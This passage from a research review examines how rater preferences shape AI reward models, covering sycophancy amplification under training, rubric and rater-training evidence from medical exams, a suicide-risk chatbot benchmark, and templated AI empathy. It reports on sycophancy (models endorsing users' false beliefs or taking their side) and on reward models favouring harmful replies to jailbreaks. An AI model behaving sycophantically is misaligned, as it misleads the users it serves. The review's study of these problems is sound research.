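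Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the reply pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, with no label showing which criterion applied. The conflict was still detectable because differences between the replies explained only 53% of the variation in the model's predicted scores, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on only one half.

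They then scored each reply by the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly dislike. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of "jailbreaks", messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The more successful of two versions of the new method reduced this to 13%. Accuracy in predicting which reply raters found more helpful fell from 68% to 66%.

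This roughly implements Jafari and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot should be more cautious when experts disagree. It doesn't protect against a heuristic that all raters share, because when they all overrate a reply, their scores are high and close together.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues analyse how training turns a modest preference among raters into a strong habit. Their example is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. With the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal solution for two replies is:

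new odds = old odds × exp(β × gap in reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model gives the soothing and the candid reply equally often, and the soothing reply scores 0.3 higher because the raters like validation. At a β of 1, the trained model gives the soothing reply 57% of the time, which is how often the raters choose it. That rises to 82% at a β of 5 and 95% at a β of 10. Without the raters' bias, the candid reply would score 0.5 higher, and a β of 10 would almost eliminate the soothing one.

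Developers can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several replies and send the one with the highest reward. With four replies, the user gets a candid one only if all four are candid, which happens one time in 16 if half of the model's replies are candid. In either case, the bias comes from the ratings, and optimisation makes it larger as long as the original model sometimes gives the soothing reply.

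When there are many possible replies, weak training increases sycophancy if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference back to the raters by averaging the log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one, over all such pairs. This average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and weak training would reduce sycophancy. The effect of strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

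To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the increase grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

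These reward models usually scored truthful answers higher, and optimising against them helped. But the questions had correct answers that a rater could look up. Raters can't look up who is right in a family quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated replies higher when the replies took their side. Reward models could well reward agreement on a larger share of messages about personal advice, though nobody seems to have measured this in the same way.

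Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than in the original model. In the birthday example, a penalty of 0.3 would make the model give the two replies equally often again. Undoing the raters' bias completely would take a penalty of 0.8, and the developer would have to know the size of the bias. The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement reliably. Detection is especially difficult for empathy, because a good reply may acknowledge that the user is hurt without endorsing what she did, and a crude detector would penalise the acknowledgement as well as the endorsement.

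### Does it help to remove inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that removing inconsistent raters moves the average rating, because many ratings do not express a genuine preference. If these raters only added random noise, removing them would make the average steadier but barely move it. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In one dataset of conversations with AI models, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

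Their main test uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI model was, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that meant nearly the same thing, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

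Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average. The paper's main result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

That figure seems too high. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters for each request and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent ones changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from inconsistent ones changed 11. These total 28 of 150, or 18.7%, so the reported figure probably adds the two results. Removing only the inconsistent raters would then have changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily, so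 the share would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset.

It is also unclear whether the "inconsistent" raters were worse. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as child harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's scores. But Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who gives the mild requests on a theme 20 and the severe ones 90 will tend to look less consistent than one who gives them all 90, but may be more careful. This could also explain why the consistent raters seemed stricter, since anyone who objects to a whole topic will look both consistent and strict.

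The reworded requests are better evidence, because the same person judged nearly the same thing twice. They show that some ratings are unstable, but not that the unstable ones lean in a particular direction. The raters judged requests instead of replies, so this result may not carry over to raters of empathy. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters improves reward models.

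Another approach is to keep every rater but trust some judgments less. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's answer is likely to reflect what that person really values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. This approach requires a way to tell when a rater's judgment is poor. A developer can test raters on factual questions with known answers, but empathy has no answer key, and repeat ratings would not reveal a heuristic that raters share.

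## Can a better rubric make a social skill measurable?

Averaging, weighting and filtering ratings don't change the question raters are asked, and a clearer question might help more. For instance, the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had to use one score to cover both a missing disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis. Employers and medical schools have spent decades rewriting their rating forms to remove problems like this.

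One way to improve a rubric is to describe the behaviour that earns each score. On a plain form, a 3 out of 4 for teamwork might mean "good". A form with behavioural anchors might give a 3 to someone who acknowledges a disagreement once it is in the open, and a 4 to someone who raises it sooner. But anchors seem to do little by themselves. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that researchers have turned from scales to training because they no longer expect better scales to make ratings more accurate or less biased. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, which concerns handlers of search dogs, a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of the raters, who may have needed to discuss the performance levels and see examples of them.

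### Counting acts or judging the whole

In a typical clinical exam, students move between short stations, and at each one an examiner watches them do a task such as interviewing a simulated patient. The examiner may tick off acts on a checklist ("asks about alcohol") or give a global rating of the whole interview. A checklist rewards completeness, though it looks more objective. An experienced doctor who finds the problem with five good questions would lose marks for the ten she didn't need to ask. *Competence by Design* describes how Canadian specialist exams moved from checklists to global ratings, which reward thoughtful answers over complete ones.

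Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues tried to find out what a checklist of expertise would have to contain (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002). They filmed 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified ones in 15-minute interviews with simulated patients, and classified everything the participants said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the qualified doctors'. The rest included empathic comments, information and summaries, which exam checklists seldom credited. But only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification". With only 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences.

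Many medical educators believe that global ratings rise with expertise and checklist scores don't. Wood and Pugh note that this belief rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared the two kinds of score at 27 stations, using first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. At just one station, global ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not, while at 13 stations both rose equally. This is good evidence against a general rule, but the claim might still hold for empathy, because in psychiatry more of the skill lies in the conversation itself.

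Checklists don't clearly make examiners agree more, either. In pooled results from simulated surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation and similar tasks, reliability between raters was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent across stations (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists). The separate scores on a global form were also more consistent with each other than the items on a checklist (0.92 against 0.66), but a halo effect would produce the same result.

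Some checklist items look factual but still require judgment. *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* describes an exam taken by 144 residents. Eight raters assessed 22 of them again from video, judging whether each action on the checklist was done correctly and in time. Their reliability was only 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness. The examiners' global ratings correlated weakly but significantly with a knowledge test (0.27), while the checklist scores did not correlate significantly with it (0.14).

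### Training raters to share a standard

Changing the rating form has limited effect because raters apply their own standards. According to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, supervisors rate the same encounter differently whatever form they use, because they attend to different things and define competence differently.

Early training programmes taught raters to avoid errors such as halo and leniency, but this sometimes made their ratings less accurate. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) describes a 1980 experiment in which 72 students rated their instructors. Students trained this way showed less halo and leniency, but their ratings were less accurate than those of untrained students. They had learned what a set of scores should look like. A rater who follows such a pattern can introduce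 new errors, for example by giving different scores for organisation and clarity to a teacher who is equally good at both.

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the standard instead. They learn what each quality means, score recorded performances, compare their scores with those of experts and discuss the differences. Two meta-analyses cited by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 and 0.50 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second. The second estimate is probably more reliable, because it comes from *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which included more than four times as many studies. Much of the benefit may come from more accurate scoring of poor performances, which untrained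 raters tend to score too generously. Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers also scored dismissive replies too generously.

Training raters to use a rubric seems to work better than having them study it on their own. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute training sessions or to private study of the rubric. The trained group agreed more closely with the correct scores, both right after training and at a later follow-up. Developers can give an AI judge a rough equivalent of this training by putting scored examples in its prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did.

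Training can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the parts of a frame-of-reference course and compared them with a demanding control group. Teaching the standard improved agreement between raters but not their accuracy. Practice ratings did improve accuracy, especially when raters received feedback on them. A developer who checks only agreement could therefore conclude that training had worked when accuracy had not improved.

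The results are less encouraging in clinical exams than in the workplace studies. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, found inconsistent effects across 20 studies. Some studies reported modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or that examiners became harsher. The gains seemed largest for borderline performances. Thampy and colleagues also note that it is unresolved whether the aim is to make examiners' scores converge or to make examiners reason alike.

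"Accuracy" in these studies usually means closeness to experts' scores, so the training can only be as good as the experts. Designers also tend to leave out cases that experts dispute. For his own study, Raczynski chose training essays from about 175 that four experts had scored, excluding those on which they split evenly. Raters trained on such a set get no practice with replies that a panel of psychiatrists would disagree about.

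### Thirty items about suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* provides the best evidence that a rubric can produce agreement about sensitive conversations. It tests VERA-MH, an automated benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 took turns playing ten users, whose risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how openly they disclosed it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 acted as the chatbots, which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

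Clinicians judged each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, conversed supportively and kept within the limits of an AI. Their scores came from a form with 30 concrete items, each tied to a rating of "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" or "High Potential for Harm". The worst behaviour determined the score, so a chatbot that did everything else well but failed to offer crisis resources when the user needed them would get the lowest rating for guiding the user to care. If the user showed no sign of risk, the clinicians could choose "Not Relevant".

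Six trained clinicians took part, and three independently rated each conversation. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, so they agreed 83% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. An AI judge, GPT-4o, used the same form and reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

These results look far better than the psychiatrists', but the two studies differed in almost every respect.

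| | Jafari and colleagues | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies on several mental health risks | 90 whole conversations, all testing responses to suicide risk |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different outlooks | Six clinicians from one company, three per conversation |
| Preparation | 90 minutes of joint practice | Training and calibration, with feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
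| Scale | 1 to 5 on eight qualities | Three levels of safety, or "Not Relevant", on five dimensions |
| Statistic | Intraclass correlation for each quality | Krippendorff's alpha for all five dimensions together |
| Agreement | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0.77 |

The difference in statistics probably favours VERA-MH. Its alpha pools five dimensions, so it rises when clinicians agree that chatbots do worse on some dimensions than on others, as in Xie and colleagues' study of group discussions. The conversations also varied widely in quality. Clinicians gave 31% of their ratings to the best level, 34% to the middle and 24% to the worst, whereas the psychiatrists' average scores were mostly close to 4 out of 5. The "Not Relevant" option seems to have little effect on alpha, which stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 in two checks that excluded many or all of the ratings involving it.

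The rubric probably helped too. On VERA-MH, a chatbot that never mentions being an AI counts as suboptimal, and one that diagnoses the user counts as potentially harmful. The psychiatrists' rubric combined the two. To find out how much such wording matters, researchers would need the same clinicians to rate the same replies with both rubrics.

Because the worst behaviour sets the score, two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale, and 27.5% of the disagreements were between the best and the worst rating. The rule also makes it important that the AI judge miss nothing serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but missed the most harm, detecting only 77% of the ratings that the clinicians considered potentially harmful. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but detected 85%.

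Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, employed all ten authors and the six clinicians. The authors also reported holding equity in the company. They acknowledge that the clinicians' shared training and risk policies may have raised agreement. They have published the conversations, ratings and code, so clinicians from elsewhere could repeat the test.

The AI judge, GPT-4o, gave the worst rating 98 times, mostly for omissions. In 45 cases the chatbot had not checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 50 it had left out a specific form of guidance, such as a crisis line. The other three involved information about suicide methods or a diagnosis. GPT-4o never gave the worst rating for unsupportive conversation, the dimension closest to empathy. The study is therefore good evidence that people and AI judges can agree on whether a chatbot took the required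 steps, but much weaker evidence that they can agree on whether it was supportive.

### Teammates who start an argument

Collaboration is also hard to measure because a group may never do anything that reveals the skill. Nobody can rate how a student handles conflict if everyone in the group agrees. PISA 2015 dealt with this by scripting simulated teammates. In another large assessment, Assessment and Teaching of 21st Century Skills (ATC21S), pairs of real students passed objects to each other on a screen and exchanged typed messages. That is closer to real teamwork, but a student's score can depend on the partner.

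*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes Vantage, Google's attempt to combine free conversation with controlled partners. A person works on a task with three AI teammates. A single language model writes all three teammates' lines and steers the conversation towards the skill being tested. To test conflict resolution, for example, it may have one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the person has shown how they deal with it.

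The team recruited 188 people aged 18 to 25 and collected 373 half-hour conversations about a debate or a science experiment. Some conversations were steered towards conflict resolution and some towards project management, while in others the AI teammates acted independently. When the steering matched the skill being measured, the AI judge found enough evidence to score conflict resolution in 85% of conversations and project management in 92%. Both rates were significantly higher than with independent teammates. Telling people to pay attention to the skill made no significant difference.

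Two education experts from New York University rated some of the conversations from 1 to 4, or chose "NA" if there was too little evidence. The team had already revised the parts of the rubric on which raters agreed poorly, and the experts went through several rounds of calibration. Even so, their kappas were only 0.45 to 0.64. This range covers both the scores and the decision whether to give one, so the experts agreed only moderately on whether there was enough evidence for a score.

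The AI judge agreed with the two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The experts' own ratings helped it do so, because Globerson and colleagues used them to fit the formula that converts the judge's scores for each turn into a score for the whole conversation. They tested the formula on conversations left out of the fitting, but the judge's scores were still calibrated to the same two experts' standards.

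Globerson and colleagues had no outside measure of collaboration, such as reports from managers or teachers, which they considered impractical to collect. Instead, they had Gemini play participants at set levels of skill and checked whether the AI judge could recover those levels. It did so more accurately when the conversation was steered. But they used the same rubric to define how the simulated participant should behave, what the teammates should provoke and what the judge should look for. The result therefore shows that Gemini can recognise behaviour written to fit the rubric, but not whether people who fit the rubric's description collaborate well at work.

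### What the items leave out

Rewriting a rubric around visible behaviour usually makes agreement easier, but the new items may no longer cover the whole skill. Kumar and colleagues' experts, for example, agreed much less about whether a reply communicated understanding than about acts they could point to. A developer might therefore replace "shows understanding" with three rubric items that almost anyone could check:

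1. The reply names an emotion that the user has expressed or implied.
2. The reply restates something that happened to the user.
3. The reply asks about the user's experience.

The woman who skipped her brother's birthday dinner wants to know if he is overreacting. A chatbot might reply, "I'm sorry to hear you're upset. You went out with your colleagues, and now your brother is being cold. How does that make you feel?" This reply earns three points out of three, and two raters would rarely disagree about the score. But it mostly repeats her message, doesn't answer her question, and overlooks that she didn't tell him until the next morning, which may be what hurt him most.

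Another reply might be, "You seem to suspect that he isn't. An apology will be easier this week than next month." It doesn't name an emotion, restate an event or ask a question, so it gets no points. But it responds to the doubt behind her question, and many people would say it shows more understanding.

Students in clinical exams already produce replies like the first. In *‘I’m sorry to hear that’*, physician associate students complained that exams pushed them to make empathic statements when they felt no empathy, and one said such statements sound false "because you have to tick the box". Medical students and tutors gave similar accounts in *Empathy in Medical Education*. *Scenes, symbols and social roles* describes an exam in which a simulated patient revealed a death in the family. The candidate was trying to collect information efficiently and gave only a brief, perfunctory acknowledgement,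 with little eye contact. An examiner with a checklist could still have ticked the item for acknowledging the loss.

The developer could add more items, such as one requiring the reply to answer the user's question. Each new item rules out some poor replies. But timing, restraint and knowing when not to validate depend on the situation, and an item for them is hard to write without a word like "appropriately". VERA-MH's description of supportive conversation uses that word for validating the user's experience. Such a word keeps the tacit part of the skill in the rubric, but raters must again decide for themselves what is appropriate.

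Vantage's rubric leaves less room for restraint. Someone who carries on with the task as if there were no disagreement gets the lowest score for identifying conflict. That is often fair, but a good colleague sometimes notices a minor quarrel and lets it pass, which looks the same in a transcript as failing to notice it. Because the AI teammates are meant to keep the disagreement going, the person can't show that leaving it alone would have worked.

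This loss of coverage can cancel out the gain in reliability. Suppose half of the variation in a skill comes from acts that a checklist can record, and the other half from timing and restraint, which are unrelated to those acts. A perfectly reliable checklist would correlate with the whole skill at only 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). One rater's global score with a reliability of 0.50 would do equally well, if the rater judged the whole skill and the errors were independent. Averaging four such raters would raise the correlation to 0.89, but adding raters would not improve the checklist score.

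If the visible acts made up 80% of the skill, the checklist would also reach 0.89, at much lower cost. It would also have an advantage if the raters shared a heuristic, such as favoring warmth, because averaging their global scores would not remove its effect.

How much a developer should rely on rubric items depends on how much of the skill raters can observe. When someone may be suicidal, much of a good response consists of acts that raters can check, and a warm tone doesn't make up for failing to ask whether the person is safe. In a family quarrel, there may be no act that every good reply must contain. A developer could use rubric items to reject replies that omit something essential, then rank the rest by the average of several people's overall ratings. The ranking would still contain any bias those people share, but a reply would not get full marks just for naming an emotion, restating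 an event and asking a question.

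## Why do raters score AI-written empathy above human empathy?

AI models name the user's feelings and restate the user's situation in nearly every supportive reply. Readers usually find these replies more empathic than replies by humans, including doctors and crisis workers. Models may have become good at empathic communication, or they may have learned to produce the signs of it that raters reward.

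### How large the advantage is

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI text, with a pooled difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

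Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference when they compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, 13 favoured AI. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, which corresponds to AI being rated more empathetic 73% of the time. Results ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of a chatbot that answered patients' complaints, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting.

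The measurements were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, most often a single question about empathy. The one study with a validated scale found a difference of only 0.15, though it covered just four common patient emails. The humans were often at a disadvantage too. Several studies used doctors' replies to strangers on internet forums, and only two involved health workers answering their own patients with access to their records. But low effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which incentives to write better replies did not narrow it.

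Length probably contributes too. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathic than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not score significantly higher. Length can't explain everything, though, because in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, two of the three models averaged 147 and 166 words and still scored higher than people, who averaged 234.

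### What changes when people know it is AI

Ong and colleagues' review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), also describes an opposite effect, in which people find a text less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested the effects of both who wrote a text and who raters were told wrote it. They used 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had found them the most human. They told raters that the author was a person or an AI, regardless of who had written the advice. In the first experiment, this label made no significant difference, but 31% of participants could not recall their instructions correctly, so many may not have noticed the label.

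The second experiment repeated the label on every page. Raters gave the advice 3.60 out of 5 for quality when they thought an AI had written it and 3.91 when they thought a person had. The real author mattered more, since GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 and people's 3.46. Raters also thought GPT-4 was better at recognising the other person's feelings, but not at sharing them.

The lower ratings may reflect more than prejudice. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy signals how close a relationship is and how committed the other person will be. A chatbot gives up nothing to express sympathy, so its sympathy is a poor guide to either. Someone who discounts it may be judging the relationship correctly, even if the words are good.

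The AI label matters less than these results suggest when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons between two AI replies. If knowing the source lowers both ratings equally, the comparison stays the same, as it does when a rater scores everything harshly. The label would affect the reward only if it lowered the ratings of some replies more than others, such as those that claim to share the user's feelings.

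### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the content of the replies by defining ten "tactics" that a reader can point to in the text: emotional expression, empowerment (praise or encouragement), validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (suggesting another way to see the situation), self-disclosure, advice, offers of personal help, and questions.

In the first study, 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support, and three AI models wrote 303. Three annotators developed the tactics together and reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on a sample of 100 replies. One of them then tagged the rest. A separate group of 500 people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, and the human replies averaged 3.71.

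The second study used newer versions of the three models, which wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 other posts. For comparison, the researchers took the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. Across both studies, they analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

The AI replies used about as many tactics as the human ones, but in a much more predictable order. Most AI replies begin with paraphrasing and validation, sometimes preceded by an expression of sympathy. They then give advice or information, often tied to the user's situation with more paraphrasing, and may go on to alternate between encouragement and further advice. These two invented replies follow this pattern from beginning to end.

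| Tactic | To the woman who skipped her brother's birthday dinner | To someone who failed a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | I'm sorry to hear that. | I'm so sorry. |
| Paraphrasing | You had a night out, and now your brother sounds cold. | You practised for months and failed at the last junction. |
| Validation | Anyone would find that painful. | It makes sense that you feel crushed. |
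| Advice | You could invite him to dinner next week. | You could book another test soon. |
| Information | People often need a few days to get over a disappointment. | Plenty of good drivers fail the first time. |
| Empowerment | You're clearly a caring sister. | You're clearly a determined person. |
| Advice | Give him some time. | Be patient with yourself. |

Both replies mention the person's own circumstances, but the sister still doesn't know whether her brother is overreacting. Asking her what she told him the next morning might have helped more, but the template has no place for a question. In the first study, 1 to 11% of replies contained a question, depending on the model.

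The researchers developed the template on replies from the first study and tested it on replies from the second. This table shows the share of replies that fit the template.

| Writer | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People (psychology background, then Reddit users) | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 83% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, then Llama 3.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5, then Qwen3 | 90% | 60% |

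When an AI reply fit the template, the template accounted for 81 to 92% of the tactics in it, on average. The template is loose, since it allows seven of the ten tactics and several of them can repeat in any order. But it fit far fewer human replies than AI replies.

Part of the difference in the second study comes from self-disclosure, which the template also leaves out. About 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned the writer's own experience, while none of the AI replies in the first study did. The second study also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tag the tactics. When the researchers tested it on the first study's replies, its overlap with the human tags averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.59 for validation. A single wrong tag can make a reply fail to fit the template, so tagging errors may account for some of the models' lower figures.

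### Skill or surface signs?

People are also taught to paraphrase and validate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out that AI replies resemble what counselling programmes and active-listening workshops teach. The writers with a psychology background also fit the template much more often than the Reddit users did, and their most common tactics were largely the same as the models'. This evidence suggests that models have learned to do what trained supporters do, and that they do it more consistently.

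The comparison with trained writers is weaker than it looks, though. The instructions they received suggested first identifying what the narrator was feeling, which is how the template starts. Gueorguieva and colleagues also can't rule out that a few of the writers used AI.

A more modest explanation, from *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026), is that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may average out their individual lapses, such as impatience or a clumsy joke. Similarly, when hundreds of people guess an animal's weight, the average is usually better than most of the guesses because individual errors cancel out. A model could therefore outscore most of the people it learned from without understanding anyone better than they do.

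However, averaging can't fully explain the AI's responses, because an average of the Reddit comments would often include self-disclosure. Later training or the wording of the request must have made self-disclosure less common.

The strongest evidence for the less flattering reading is that the template leaves out questions. The rating scheme in Kumar and colleagues' study that counts unsolicited advice against the supporter draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method, and on training in empathic listening. It gives credit for validation, paraphrasing and questions that encourage the person to say more. By that standard, the typical AI reply starts well but then tends to give advice when it could ask a question. The models gave advice in 89 to 99% of replies in the first study and 55 to 81% in the second, though some of the people posting may have wanted it.

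Questions may be rare because they become useful only once the person answers, and these studies used single written replies that nobody answered. By contrast, an observer can see straight away that a reply has restated the problem or offered a plan. If raters undervalue questions for this reason, they all make the same error, so adding more raters wouldn't help.

The most plausible answer is that models have learned the part of counsellors' skill that shows in a single reply. Whether to validate someone depends on the situation, and a habit of validating everyone can turn into sycophancy. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that a model that replies in the same way to very different situations must be ignoring some of their differences.

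Their study can't establish whether the template is popular, or why. The raters preferred the AI replies, which mostly fit the template, but those replies also differed from the human ones in other ways, such as polish. The researchers don't report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than replies that didn't. This would be simple to check among the human replies in the first study, since about 117 fit the template and 173 didn't.

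The study also did not trace the template to reward training. All six models were already fully trained, so the pattern could have come from counselling texts in their training data, example replies written by developers, or rewards based on ratings. The prompt may also have encouraged the pattern. In the first study, the prompt instructed each model to act as a "peer supporter" and write an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words, which leaves little room for an exchange. Comparing the same model before and after reward training, with several prompts, would help separate these causes. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and Qwen's fit to the template fell by 30 points between versions, so newer models may write differently.

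### How the people being helped respond

Every rater in the studies Howcroft and colleagues reviewed was an observer rather than the person who had asked for help. Kumar and colleagues found that observers and recipients can disagree. Festor and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people received replies to their own emotional experiences. In one, by Yin and colleagues, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, provided they believed a human was writing. In the other, by Rubin and colleagues, people found replies less empathic when they believed an AI had written them and were willing to wait much longer for a human reply.

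Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each participant a partner, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and had them chat live for five minutes. Among the 944 people analyzed, those who had chosen an AI gave higher ratings for empathy and enjoyment if they got one than if they got a human. Those who had chosen a human did not rate the AI as significantly more empathic or enjoyable than the human, although they were somewhat more satisfied with it.

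An AI judge found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to people who had chosen it and its messages to people who hadn't. If that is right, similar messages affected people differently depending on what they wanted. A reward based only on the text would miss this. The human partners were other participants with five minutes to help a stranger, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI compares with a friend or a therapist.

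The conversation also changed whom people wanted to talk to next. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In a further study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, 28 days of daily conversations shifted preferences from humans to AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

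People may want to return to a chatbot even if it doesn't help them. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The researchers had told the chatbot to listen actively, validate emotions and express care, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The student and chatbot groups both exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so a lack of contact doesn't explain the chatbot's result.

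Other evidence is mixed. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot seemed to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered again about a year later, and people may have turned to chatbots because their lives were getting worse.

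Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on repetition in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, one of the models in the template study, to make five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one assigned version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warmer versions, and the other half from their growing to like the colder ones.

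People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the warmer versions. Yet those versions left people sadder about the conversations ending and more interested in future AI companionship. The warmer versions improved mood slightly after each conversation, but had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being after a month. People did not find them more helpful than the colder versions in the first session or the last.

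Kirk and colleagues tested warmth, including jokes and claims of personal experience, rather than the template, so nobody yet knows whether paraphrasing and validation lose their appeal in the same way. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the template after several conversations. If they do, ratings of single replies will overstate how much people value it, as Kirk and colleagues found for warmth. A developer could check by asking the same users to rate the same style of reply in the first week and again in the fourth.

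## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric or a rater's approval?

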